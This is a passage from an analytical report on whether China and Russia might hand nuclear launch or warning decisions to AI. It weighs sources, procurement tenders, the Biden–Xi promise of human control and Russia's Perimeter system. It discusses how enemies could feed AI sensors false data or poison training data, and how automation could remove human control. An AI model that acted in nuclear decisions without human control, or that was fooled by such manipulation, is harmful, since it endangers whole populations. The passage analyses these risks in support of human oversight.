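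More recent evidence suggests that China has moved ahead in sensing and assessment. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that China has integrated AI into radars and early-warning platforms, where it helps with situational awareness and decision-making. She also lists AI guidance for hypersonic gliders and for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. These findings go well beyond the even chance estimated in 2022. But she relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, which may describe what a manufacturer hopes to sell, and none of the uses she lists gives a machine the launch decision.

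Yuan (2026) is more cautious, writing in *China and AI-Military Integration* that public information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. He finds that Chinese analysts have little trust in AI for nuclear command and want people to remain central. They worry about errors that nobody can predict or explain, and about data corrupted by an enemy.

There is less new evidence about Russia. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that the fragmentary evidence available suggests Russians are also sceptical about delegating launch decisions to machines. He still calls Russia a "wild card", because it built Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that it has reportedly tested. A working Poseidon would show that Russia can build a weapon that steers itself across an ocean, but it wouldn't show that Russia can automate the very different task of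 deciding whether a nuclear war has begun.

### Chips, people and data

American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. Yuan writes that the PLA still obtains critical components from abroad, and that China trails the United States in military AI but is catching up quickly. Private companies do much of the leading AI work, and a policy called military-civil fusion helps the PLA use their technology and expertise. The PLA already has robot dogs that run on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

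Russia is in a weaker position than China. Western governments cut off its legal supply of advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, many of its programmers emigrated, and it has no comparable AI industry. But it can smuggle in some chips and run the models that DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download.

These shortages are more likely to hold back large models that could advise leaders on their options than to prevent automated launch. Training a leading language model takes an enormous data centre, but a specialised program for detecting launches needs little computing power by today's standards, and either country could find the chips for it. Soviet engineers processed satellite warnings on computers far weaker than a modern phone. Sanctions would therefore do almost nothing to stop either country from building a crude automatic trigger.

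Suitable data are harder to get than chips. Russia has years of combat data from Ukraine, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Russia's advantage may be small. Singer argues that no two wars are the same and that data from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's conflicts. Data from a conventional war would presumably be an even poorer guide to a nuclear one.

### Does weakness prevent automation or encourage it?

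Analysts who agree that a country is technically weak can draw opposite conclusions about the risk. One argument is that the country cannot automate nuclear decisions, so its weakness makes others safer. The other is that it will rely on automation to compensate for poor sensors and unreliable officers, and that its automated systems will be worse than other countries'.

McDonnell and colleagues use the second argument when they treat China's weak early warning as a reason to expect interest in AI. The same weakness could also explain why they found no sign of such a programme. Without other evidence, the weakness doesn't show whether China will pursue one.

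An example with invented figures shows how poor sensors could make automation both more tempting and more dangerous.

| Sensors | Officers judge correctly | Machine judges correctly | Gain from the machine | Machine's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 96% | 98% | 2 points | 2% |
| Poor | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 15% |

The state with poor sensors gains much more from the machine, but its machine is wrong more than seven times as often as the other state's. The example assumes that bad data reduce officers' accuracy more than the machine's. That is plausible when the problem is noise, because software can find patterns that a tired officer would miss. But software cannot recover what a sensor never recorded, such as a launch outside the coverage of Russia's few remaining satellites in 2014.

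Both arguments can be right, because they usually concern different weaknesses. A shortage of chips or engineers limits how much a state can automate, while poor sensors and distrusted officers affect how much it wants to. Russia may well have both problems. If so, it would want more automation than it could make work, though it could still settle for a simple system. China's technical limits are loosening every year, which weakens the argument that they will keep it from automating.

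Limited expertise can also make people trust machines too much. Horowitz reports that in an experiment he ran with Lauren Kahn, people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a little were the most overconfident, and those who knew more judged it better. The most dangerous country may therefore be one with enough skill to install an AI system but too little to understand its limits.

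Published military writing suggests that specialists in both countries are aware of AI's risks. McDonnell and colleagues found that Russian military thinkers were well aware of the hype about AI, and worried that enemies could attack through AI systems or that design errors could damage their own forces. Chinese scholars have similar worries. According to Saalman, a 2018 Tsinghua University report warned that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. But these specialists may have little influence on leaders' decisions, and the Tsinghua warning implies that a state might deploy a system it knows to be unsafe.

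### The lack of data from nuclear wars

Singer objects that there are no training data from nuclear war. This objection is strongest for assessment and recommending options, and weaker for sensing. The Soviet Union carried out 715 nuclear tests and China 45, so engineers in both countries have real measurements of nuclear explosions. Missile tests and space launches also provide data on real launches. Horowitz considers launch detection a fairly well-defined problem, and therefore relatively easy to train an algorithm for.

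Nobody has a record of a large nuclear attack, or of how governments behave once one begins. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned from peacetime data to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for nuclear retaliation. In a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy might choose a cyberattack over a missile strike to de-escalate, and the program could still recommend nuclear retaliation.

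Horowitz has a good reply to the general objection. He points out that human operators have never seen a nuclear attack either, and that they train on the same simulations. He thinks a program should be judged against how well people did the job before it. A program that makes mistakes could still be an improvement on exhausted officers who make more.

But people can draw on knowledge from outside their training. Petrov, for example, doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. A program that only detected the heat of rockets would not have checked whether the number was plausible unless its designers had included that check. Officers also differ, so a second officer may catch the first one's mistake, while identical copies of a program will all make the same mistake.

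### Why simulations cannot settle the matter

Suppose a government switches on an automated launch system for a three-day crisis, and the system checks for an attack once a minute. That makes 4,320 checks, and a single false positive would start a nuclear war. To keep the chance of that below 1 per cent, the system must give a false positive less than once in 432,000 checks. Under a standard statistical rule, engineers would need about 1.3 million error-free tests to be 95 per cent confident that the system was this reliable.

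They could run that many tests on a computer in a reasonable time, but the tests would show only that the system works in simulation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a real crisis includes something the simulation left out, and that the system misreads it half the time. The chance of a mistaken launch is then at least 5 per cent, five times the limit, however many simulated tests the system has passed.

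The 1983 alarm was a failure of this kind. Engineers could have simulated sunlight reflecting off clouds at that angle only if they had known it would matter. An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for attacks the defender has not imagined. McDonnell and colleagues point out that missile guidance software trained on the defences an enemy shows in peacetime and those it is expected to use in war might meet something different from both.

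A simple trigger suffers less from this problem because it depends on fewer assumptions. Engineers can check whether a seismic sensor distinguishes explosions from earthquakes, and they can design the trigger to require several explosions in different places. But the trigger would also have to recognise the collapse of a country's communications during a nuclear attack, which engineers cannot rehearse.

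### Could an enemy feed the system false inputs?

Singer's other technical objection is that an opponent could manipulate the data, by faking the signals that reach a sensor or corrupting the examples from which a program learns. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry about both, and about enemies disguising their mobile launchers to fool the software that searches for them. According to Singer, the PLA's recent wargames include ways to deceive enemy AI. This gives the officers who practise it good reason to doubt their own systems.

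An enemy would rarely want to make an automated retaliation system fire, because it would be the target. It would gain more by blinding the system so that it failed to respond to a real attack. A leader who feared this would have less reason to rely on the system, because it would do little to deter an enemy that could disable it. A false launch is more likely to come from a third party that wants two other countries to fight, or from an enemy's interference that goes wrong.

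Some sensors are easier to deceive than others. Faking the seismic shock, flash and radiation of several nuclear explosions at once would be extremely difficult. It is much easier to cut communications or show misleading images to a program that searches for missile launchers. Singer's objection is therefore a strong argument against letting AI interpret ambiguous data and launch on its own, but a weaker one against a trigger that requires signs of nuclear explosions.

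### How much the progress of 2026 changes

AI systems became much more capable in 2026, which weakens the argument that there is too little data to train a nuclear system. A general model can reason about situations that do not appear in its training data, so a nuclear version would not need data from thousands of real nuclear wars. AI can also help engineers write more varied simulations and look for flaws in their software. The same abilities would help an attacker look for inputs that fool the software.

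Singer expects AI systems to keep making errors however far the technology advances, partly because training data can never fully represent the real world.

Even a small error rate adds up when a system has to be right every time. A model with a 3 per cent chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right about 86 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. A system that checked for an attack every minute would need to be right thousands of times in a row.

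A warning system would probably use specialised software, which might be far more reliable at its one task than a general model but less able to reason about unfamiliar situations. AI progress in 2026 has made it easier to build a system that gives impressive advice in a crisis, but has done much less to show that such a system would avoid a rare, disastrous mistake.

### Building a system and trusting it

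Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often expect too much of a technology at first and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it too little, perhaps because they remember its early failures. He thinks military caution and testing will usually keep unreliable systems out of service, and he cites the difficulty of validating AI as a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

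Soviet experience is less reassuring, since the satellite system behind the 1983 alarm was in service even though Petrov knew it was unreliable. A better system can also make users less careful. Horowitz points out that nobody relies much on an algorithm that is no better than a coin toss, but people may stop questioning one that is right nine times out of ten.

*Averting AI Armageddon* (Stokes et al., CNAS, 2025) argues that the danger of using AI depends partly on the role people play and on whether the AI becomes a single point of failure. A country can therefore use a program it does not fully trust, as long as people can compare its output with other evidence and have time to reject it. Automated launch removes that protection, so a country would need to trust the same software far more to launch weapons than to give advice.

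A country could also come close to automated launch without meaning to. McDonnell and colleagues imagine one program that passes launch authority to the highest-ranking survivor who can still reach the forces, and another that sends launch orders automatically. If the first program malfunctioned, someone without proper authority could order a launch, and there would be little time to stop it. Horowitz accepts that many small uses of AI, each good but imperfect, might interact in ways that are hard to measure, and that this would be a reason for him to worry more. Testing each program separately would not reveal such a failure, and testing them together would require a realistic simulation of a nuclear war.

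## Which sources do analysts trust, and why?

Analysts outside government can't inspect or test Chinese or Russian launch software. They rely on what officials, officers, engineers and retired insiders say about it, and they disagree about whom to believe. An analyst who reads Chinese engineering journals will get a different impression of Beijing's plans than one who talks to Chinese scholars at conferences.

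### What five assessments rely on

*Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, combines existing research on AI, nuclear forces and the American, Chinese and Russian militaries for readers who do not specialise in any of them. Its opening notes cite a congressional commission, a State Department advisory board and two earlier CNAS reports on military AI, one about China and one about Russia. The report is a good guide to informed opinion in Washington, but it can be no more reliable than the studies it combines.

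The European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of past and present European leaders, tried to find out what experts in different countries thought about AI in nuclear decisions. It commissioned bibliographies of Chinese, Russian, French and British writing on the subject, held two workshops, and ran confidential dialogues with experts from those four countries and the United States. Saltini (2023) brought the results together in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. Su and Yuan (2023) compiled the Chinese bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, and printed the original text beside their translations so that readers can check them.

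Jingdong Yuan wrote about the subject again in May 2026, this time alone, citing Chinese journals, PLA Daily, government papers, unofficial dialogues and much American research. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute worked mainly from Chinese documents, declassified intelligence and satellite images.

Gordon Chang's article for the Pacific Research Institute has 22 notes. Twelve cite e-mails, text messages or phone calls with the same four commentators, two cite Chang's own earlier writing, and none cites a Chinese military text.

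The table compares the sources used in four of these assessments. It leaves out the CNAS synthesis because much of its evidence comes from other analysts. The entries for the Aerospace Studies Institute are based on the description in The Washington Times. A dash means that an assessment makes no evident use of that kind of source.

| Kind of source | ELN | Yuan | Aerospace Studies Institute | Chang |
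|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Some for China, none for Russia | Heavy | Some | Little |
| Military and technical writings | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | – |
| Retired insiders | Little | – | – | Heavy |
| Unofficial dialogues | Heavy | Some | – | – |
| US government reports | Some | Little | Heavy | Some |
| Imagery | – | – | Heavy | Second-hand |
| Press reports | Little | Some | – | Some |

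### Why analysts trust or discount each kind of source

Official statements show what a government is willing to say in public, and a change in their wording can be informative. Sceptics rely on them most. Shanahan treats the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi as evidence of a "growing international consensus" that AI must not replace human judgment in nuclear launches. The usual objection is that such promises are easy to make and nobody can verify them. Singer says the two leaders agreed easily because neither would ever have considered giving AI the decision. That may be right, but a leader who planned to do so could have agreed just as easily, because no inspections would follow.

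Official papers are also worded vaguely enough to leave governments flexibility. Su and Yuan point out that China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for responsible development but does not define it. China's November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without specifying which systems are relevant.

Military and technical writings show which ideas are circulating and which problems engineers are working on. In 2019, Elsa Kania used PLA research to work out where AI might enter China's nuclear command system, from early warning to targeting. She was careful to describe these uses as things the PLA was exploring or might choose to do. Analysts who discount a military article usually do so because it may be one officer's proposal, which nobody in authority has accepted. The article may also have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In one passage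 that Su and Yuan translate, the main purpose of AI in the military's "fire" command system is to make combat aircraft more intelligent and automatic. An analyst who searched Chinese journals for "AI" and "command and control" would find this passage, even though it contains no information about missiles.

Unlike documents, retired insiders can answer questions about how a system worked. They matter most for Russia, because much of the public knowledge of Perimeter comes from Yarynich and a few others. But their memories may be faulty and their knowledge out of date. It can also be hard to tell what a retired official knows. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, saying of Perimeter, "I believe it is operational." Work may have seen secret intelligence in office, or he may be relying on public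 accounts. His remark is about whether the system works, not whether a human has to decide. The article adds that Perimeter can launch missiles automatically, and a hurried reader could easily attribute that claim to Work too.

Unofficial dialogues bring together scholars, retired officers and sometimes serving officers, who can speak more freely than diplomats. Saltini relies on them heavily, and Yuan mentions several, including regular meetings since 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. But a participant may repeat an approved line, and outsiders cannot check what was said in confidence.

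This kind of evidence has been partially tested once. In 2023 Saltini found that Chinese official sources had not directly addressed AI's role in nuclear weapons, but she reported an informal consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that humans would keep the final authority. A year later Xi publicly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the experts had evidently described Beijing's position accurately. That does not show that they were speaking independently, since people repeating an approved line would also describe it accurately.

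US government reports draw on intercepted messages, classified satellite images and human sources that think tanks don't have, but readers can't check this evidence. Chang cites Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who wrote in November 2025 that the CIA believes Russia and China have both carried out nuclear tests above the American zero-yield standard. Readers aren't told why the CIA believes this. Critics also suspect governments of exaggerating threats. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead.

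Satellite images are the hardest evidence to dismiss, because a country can't easily fake several hundred silos. They show where bunkers and missiles are, but not who has authority to launch. They can also lend credibility to claims that go well beyond what they show. Richard Fisher, one of Chang's four commentators, cites commercial images of what looks like tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site, then says it is "very likely" that China has carried out very small nuclear explosions there, which the images don't show.

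Press reports are useful mainly because they lead to better sources. The Washington Times gave the Aerospace Studies Institute's findings a much wider audience but did not discuss how much readers should trust the Chinese documents behind them.

### Ambition in journals, restraint in interviews

Analysts' sources influence their conclusions. An analyst who read only Chinese technical journals would find enthusiasm for AI in early warning, missile guidance and command systems, while one who relied on official position papers and interviews would be told repeatedly that humans must stay in control. Su and Yuan collected both kinds of material in one document, so a reader can find support there for either impression.

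Engineers' accounts can conflict with those of diplomats and scholars even when nobody is lying, partly because they have different reasons for writing and speaking. An engineer gets published by proposing something new, and rarely needs to discuss who should authorise a launch. A diplomat or scholar speaking to foreigners wants to reassure them, and may know very little about classified programmes.

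The intended audience probably matters more than the type of document. Chinese officials sound ambitious when they address their own country and restrained in papers written for the United Nations. At home, the government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi told the 2022 Party congress to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Chinese journals also publish many warnings, including those Yuan reports about errors and corrupted data. An analyst could therefore quote officials to show ambition and journals to show restraint.

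A Chinese passage that sounds ambitious may not describe Chinese plans. In 2023 Su and Yuan translated a Chinese text that lists three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons: to analyse intelligence and support decisions, to improve command and control, and to make launchers more autonomous. The passage does not name a country, but Su and Yuan presented it as an example of Chinese research into an AI-enabled nuclear command system. Three years later Yuan attributed almost the same list to other major powers, as developments that Chinese analysts were watching. If the later reading is right, a Western analyst could mistake a Chinese description of American or Russian programmes for a Chinese plan.

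Analysts have fewer official sources to work with on Russia than on China. Saltini's survey covers five uses of AI in nuclear forces, such as early warning and targeting, and separates official sources from expert ones. It cites Chinese official sources for three of the five uses and Russian official sources for none. The experts it cites on Russia say AI already helps with day-to-day decisions, and think it could help plan retaliation and perhaps relay launch orders semi-automatically. They broadly agree that humans should remain central to any decision to use nuclear weapons. Without official papers on the subject, analysts can't tell how closely these experts' views match the government's.

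### Language, training and employer

Analysts' backgrounds probably affect which sources they use and how they read them. The best evidence concerns language. China's 2015 defence white paper used the Chinese word that analysts now translate as "intelligentised", meaning transformed by AI, but the official English version said "smart". An analyst who read only the English version could easily have missed an early sign of a major military programme.

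Translators can also make the same phrase sound more or less threatening. A senior Chinese general, Liu Guozhi, urged the PLA to seize the chance for *wandao chaoche*, which literally means overtaking on a bend. In their 2023 bibliography, Su and Yuan translated this as "change paradigms", which sounds like a remark about innovation. In 2026, Yuan translated it as overtaking on the curve and explained that the PLA wants to overtake the United States. Both translations are defensible, but the general would seem more competitive to an analyst who read only the second.

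Analysts who read Chinese still reach different views. Kania and Yuan both work closely with Chinese material, but Kania's study concentrates on what the PLA might do with new technology, while Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts see AI in nuclear weapons as tentative and limited. They wrote seven years apart and asked different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that training matters too. Saltini reports "general confusion" among arms control specialists about what AI is and how its different forms might affect nuclear command. Someone who cannot distinguish a fixed-rule program from a language model may read "AI in early warning" as far more alarming, or far more ordinary, than it is. In the ELN's crisis exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI, while younger ones were more inclined to trust AI output. This suggests that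 background affects how people judge machines in a crisis, but we can only guess whether it also affects how they judge Chinese or Russian plans.

The influence of employers and funders on analysts is mostly suspected rather than shown. The State Department's arms control bureau paid for the ELN project and also commissioned the CNA survey by McDonnell and colleagues, published seven months earlier. Both found that Russia was already using AI to support commanders' decisions. The shared funder might explain this agreement, but so might the evidence or the influence of the CNA survey, which Saltini had read and cites. One could also suspect the ELN of recommending more dialogue because it organises dialogues, though the recommendation may still be good.

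Singer implies more broadly that research funding has helped keep attention on an unlikely danger. His article lists ten funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the US Department of Defense, the AI company Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. His suggestion is plausible, since researchers study what someone will pay for. But his list does not compare funded and unfunded research, so it can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

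A similar career does not guarantee similar views either. Shanahan and Blaine Holt, another of Chang's commentators, are both retired American generals. Shanahan sees governments moving towards agreement on human control, while Holt expects a world in which algorithms make life-or-death decisions without people. A fairer test of how background affects analysts' views would be to give analysts from different professions the same documents, with the authors' names removed, and compare their forecasts.

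### Tracing the claim that China rejected limits

Chang's forecast that China will automate its launch decisions depends heavily on the claim that, at talks in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing rejected American proposals to limit AI in nuclear launches. For this he cites a Washington Times article by Bill Gertz from 24 June 2024, headlined "White House Says Beijing Rejects Call to Restrict AI Use in Nuclear Weapons Use". Gertz also wrote the newspaper's story on the Aerospace Studies Institute.

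The only official Chang quotes on the subject is Tarun Chhabra, then director of technology at the National Security Council, which advises the American president. Chhabra says that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision, that this is long-standing American policy, and that all countries should sign up to it. The quoted remarks explain what Washington wanted, but not what the Chinese delegates said in Geneva or why.

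Chang then quotes two commentators, Fisher and Brandon Weichert. Fisher says the Chinese Communist Party wants nuclear superiority and favours arms control only for others. Weichert says China is "marrying" its nuclear missiles to AI. The notes date Weichert's e-mail to 24 June 2024, the day Gertz's article appeared, and Fisher's to 25 June, so both were very probably reacting to the news. Neither offers separate evidence about the talks, and Chang gives no source for Weichert's claim beyond the e-mail.

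Chang also makes a stronger claim later in the article. Chang first writes that China "rejected" proposals during talks, but later describes a "refusal to even discuss" a ban. Rejecting a proposal during talks does, in some sense, involve discussing it.

All of this may rest on one side's account of a closed meeting. That account could well be true, because White House officials were in a position to know and China often resists American arms control proposals, but commentary on it is not independent confirmation.

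Chang quotes Joe Wang, a former State Department official, who guessed in November 2023 that even "the craziest dictator" could agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Chang replies that Xi rejected any agreement on AI with America. That claim was out of date when Chang used it. His latest notes date from November 2025, a year after Xi and Biden had affirmed the need for human control. An analyst who distrusts Beijing could reasonably argue that their statement meant little, but Chang does not mention it.

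He is also selective in his evidence, treating China's refusal as a sincere guide to its intentions while dismissing its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by believing every promise and explaining away every refusal. A country can refuse to sign for many reasons. In February 2026 the United States, like China, stayed out of an international declaration on military AI, and few Western analysts would conclude from that alone that Washington plans to automate its nuclear forces.

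### When several sources are really one

Claims about Perimeter can change in a similar way as writers repeat them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls Perimeter a precedent for "semi-autonomous" launch systems because it passes launch authority to a lower-level official. Chang calls the control "autonomous" without citing a source or mentioning the official.

More careful work can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because the field is small. Of the first 50 notes in Saltini's report, 11 cite the same 2020 report from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Fei Su, one of that report's five authors, also co-wrote the Chinese bibliography for the ELN. If the SIPRI report and the bibliography agree about China, they are not fully independent evidence. CNAS and Saltini are not fully independent on Russia either, since both cite the specialist Samuel Bendett.

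Chinese writing that Western analysts study sometimes repeats Western ideas. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose discussion of AI in nuclear forces follows a 2019 article by James Johnson, a Western scholar whose work Saltini also cites. A Western writer who quoted the two analysts as evidence of Chinese military thinking would partly be quoting Johnson. Their choice of Johnson still shows which foreign ideas they found useful, but it is weak evidence of an original Chinese plan.

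Something similar happens with the three factors that CNAS, a Washington think tank, uses to judge the danger of AI, including whether it becomes a single point of failure. Yuan repeats all three in a section on Chinese perspectives. The note credits CNAS and an article from PLA Daily, but a reader who skipped it could mistake the framework for a Chinese one. Horowitz (2026) also cites the CNAS report, and Yuan cites Horowitz, so a reader can encounter the same report by several routes.

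Counting notes is therefore a poor way to measure evidence. Yuan's brief lists the CNAS report twice with different dates, February 2025 and February 2026, so a reader might mistake it for two reports. Another note, for a claim about how Beijing sees American military AI, contains only the words "Chinese sources here", presumably an unfilled placeholder. The next note cites a Chinese article on the same subject, so the claim is probably sound.

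## How have analysts drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence?

Analysts have drawn both reassuring and alarming conclusions about nuclear automation from the same Chinese procurement requests, the same promise by two presidents and the same few remarks by Russian officials.

### No nuclear projects in Chinese tenders

In 2023 and 2024 the PLA published more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes those that concern command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The PLA wanted software to predict political tensions from news and social media, recognise submarines by their sound and calculate the orbits of satellites. It also requested a deepfake system and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or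 drones at once.

They describe no request for software to help decide on a nuclear launch, and Singer takes this as a sign of restraint.

The PLA's openness about other sensitive subjects is the best support for this reading. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how specific some of its public requests were, including ones about offensive cyber operations and psychological warfare. If the PLA had been buying much AI for nuclear command, it might well have revealed something about that too.

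The opposite reading is that a nuclear project would never have appeared in this collection, because it contains no classified documents. The PLA published the requests to attract companies, especially ones that had not worked with it before. Many were for small sums, with deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons systems, although China was acquiring warships and missiles in those years, so a program's absence from the collection does not show that it didn't exist.

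Even within the collection, the PLA seems to have been less open about more sensitive subjects. Its requests on targeting in space were noticeably shorter and less detailed than the others. Nuclear command is even more sensitive, so the PLA may have published nothing about it.

The study also does not appear to have been a search for nuclear projects. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out AI-related requests, had a model translate them, and then read a "large subset" themselves. They left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers. They also chose not to count requests by military task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. So when Singer writes that nuclear decisions "did not feature once", he is describing what they reported, which is weaker evidence than a count of zero. Other analysts can't easily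 check this, because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite individual documents.

Lora Saalman found that China has already integrated AI into radars and early-warning platforms. If she is right, the PLA must have acquired that software somehow, yet Probasco and colleagues describe no request for software to detect a missile attack. Their collection may have missed it because the PLA obtained it from its usual contractors, and could miss software for launch decisions for the same reason. Saalman's industry sources may exaggerate, though, which would make this weak evidence of a gap in the collection.

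The two readings differ only in their assumption about how likely a nuclear project, if one existed, was to appear among unclassified advertisements. For an automated launch system, the chance seems very small, because the work would probably go to trusted state contractors. The absence of nuclear projects is slightly more informative about advice software, since China's best language models come from commercial companies of the kind these advertisements were meant to attract. But this absence is not evidence of a secret project either, because the PLA would publish nothing about automated launch whether it was hiding a system or had none.

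Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose decision-making it does not trust. An analyst who expects automated launch could treat this as a first step towards it, because an army that doubts its officers' decisions might eventually let machines make them. Singer could reply that the same software would let Beijing supervise weak officers more closely, leaving more power with the top leader.

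Singer's reply is stronger for nuclear weapons, because Xi, not these officers, decides whether to use them. Also, the PLA's complaint is about the officers' competence, whereas the argument that a distrustful ruler will prefer machines is mainly about their loyalty. Software that suggests better targets can help an incompetent officer but doesn't prevent disloyalty.

The finding fits the indirect-influence view best, because an officer whose superiors consider him a poor judge would find it hard to overrule a computer. Some of the requests were for tools to help commanders or leaders understand world events, including a system that would use large AI models to combine video, images, speech and text from news and government sources, and software to predict how events would develop. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such tools could lead to miscalculation and escalation.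 They add that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to Chinese leaders who use software to interpret events. Xi could use such a forecast in a nuclear crisis even if the officer who ordered the software never thought about nuclear weapons. The lack of nuclear tenders would therefore not reassure an analyst who worries mainly about this danger.

### Promises of human control

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, contains a very similar promise. According to Singer, the American defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop.

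Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment at the start of May 2024. China refused at talks in Geneva later that month, according to the White House.

That August, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the refusal was raising concerns that Beijing might be considering an automated system that would fire if a nuclear first strike killed China's leaders. The newspaper did not say who had these concerns. It also reported that American officials did not know how China's missile forces would use AI in a crisis. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told reporters he "would hope" that China and Russia understood the need for humans in the loop, but he offered no evidence that they did.

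On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still counted China as committed to human control.

Singer thinks the promise was easy because neither leader had ever considered automating the decision. An analyst who distrusts Beijing would agree that it was easy for Xi to make, and would disagree only about whether he had a plan to give up. Analysts will judge the promise sincere or false depending on whether they already believe that China plans to automate.

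But if the promise was so easy, it is odd that China refused to make a similar one in May. The Washington Times reported that Chinese officials said even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine nuclear deterrence, which may explain the refusal. A country with a smaller arsenal may benefit if its enemy is unsure how it would retaliate. This would explain why Beijing rejected talks between experts, which could reveal something about its command system, but accepted a single sentence from the two presidents, which reveals almost nothing.

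China may also have been holding back an easy concession to bargain with at a summit, since its officials were protesting against American restrictions on chips at the time. Either explanation could be true whether or not China has a secret plan for automated launch.

Singer's explanation works less well for Xi than for Biden. He argues that an elected leader who proposed giving nuclear decisions to AI would face a public outcry and probably lose office. Xi does not face voters, so only Singer's argument about control applies to him, and that argument is weaker for a system that would act after the leader's death.

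The wording of the promises matters too. Singer writes that Biden and Xi agreed AI should "never be granted the authority to initiate a nuclear launch", but they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision", which is less clear. The table applies the 2022 and 2024 wordings to five possible systems. Neither text defines its terms, so some entries are debatable.

| System | Western wording, 2022 | Biden and Xi's wording, 2024 |
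|---|---|---|
| Always on, launches without a human decision | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Switched on by a leader in a crisis, then launches by itself | Probably ruled out | Unclear, since the leader decided to switch it on |
| Backup whose crew decides whether to launch | Allowed | Allowed |
| Direct link from the leader to missiles without crews | Unclear | Allowed |
| Warning software whose verdict nobody checks | Ruled out if the verdict is "critical" | Allowed |

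The second row is the most important for China. A system that Xi would switch on only in a severe crisis is the kind of automated launch most compatible with Party control, and also the kind against which the 2024 wording is weakest. He could build one and argue that he had kept his word because a human had decided to activate it, though the American government would probably disagree.

The last row shows why the promise does little to reassure those who worry about indirect influence. A leader could keep full control over the decision and still rely on a computer's mistaken report of an attack.

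A promise that nobody can verify may still have some effect. An automated threat can frighten an enemy only if the government announces it, and by announcing one Xi would publicly break his word. The promise therefore hinders automation meant for coercion more than a secret system meant for retaliation. It may also help Chinese officers who oppose automated launch, since they can now quote Xi. Both effects are modest, and Xi could change his mind.

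Russia has made no comparable promise. Analysts who believe that Perimeter launches automatically say this is because Russia has already given up human control. But Russia could use the 2024 wording whether or not the system is automatic. It could do so without changing anything if a crew still makes the final decision, as the best evidence suggests, and it could lie if the system is fully automatic.

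Moscow had other reasons to refuse to make the promise. It was rejecting most arms control talks with Washington over American support for Ukraine, and it may want its enemies to be unsure what Perimeter can do. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of automated launch and somewhat better evidence that Russia values this uncertainty.

### What Russian officials say about Perimeter

Russian officials have occasionally mentioned Perimeter in public. In December 2011, Lieutenant General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the system existed and was on combat duty.

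English-language accounts differ about what else Karakayev said. In Yuri Nosovsky's Pravda.Ru article, republished by Equipo Nizkor as *Russia's secret shield* (2017), he says that the command for a retaliatory strike may come "from the system, not people". In Military Review's anonymous article *System "Perimeter"*, he says only that Perimeter could transmit the necessary signals to the launchers and that a nuclear strike is very unlikely. Ryabikhin mentions only his confirmation that the system is on duty.

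In Nosovsky's version, the commander of the missile forces seems to confirm automated launch, but in the other he describes a way to relay an order. Both could be loose paraphrases of the same remark, that the order can reach the missiles through Perimeter if normal communications fail. An officer in a bunker could still have given that order, so Nosovsky's wording is poor evidence that a machine makes the decision. Nosovsky also describes Perimeter as a form of artificial intelligence while admitting that no one knows exactly how it works.

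"The 'Perimeter' system is functioning, and it is even improved," Colonel General Viktor Yesin told the weekly Zvezda in November 2018, according to an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. President Trump had recently announced that the United States would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Asked whether the system could guarantee retaliation, Yesin said that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first strike, and that few would be left.

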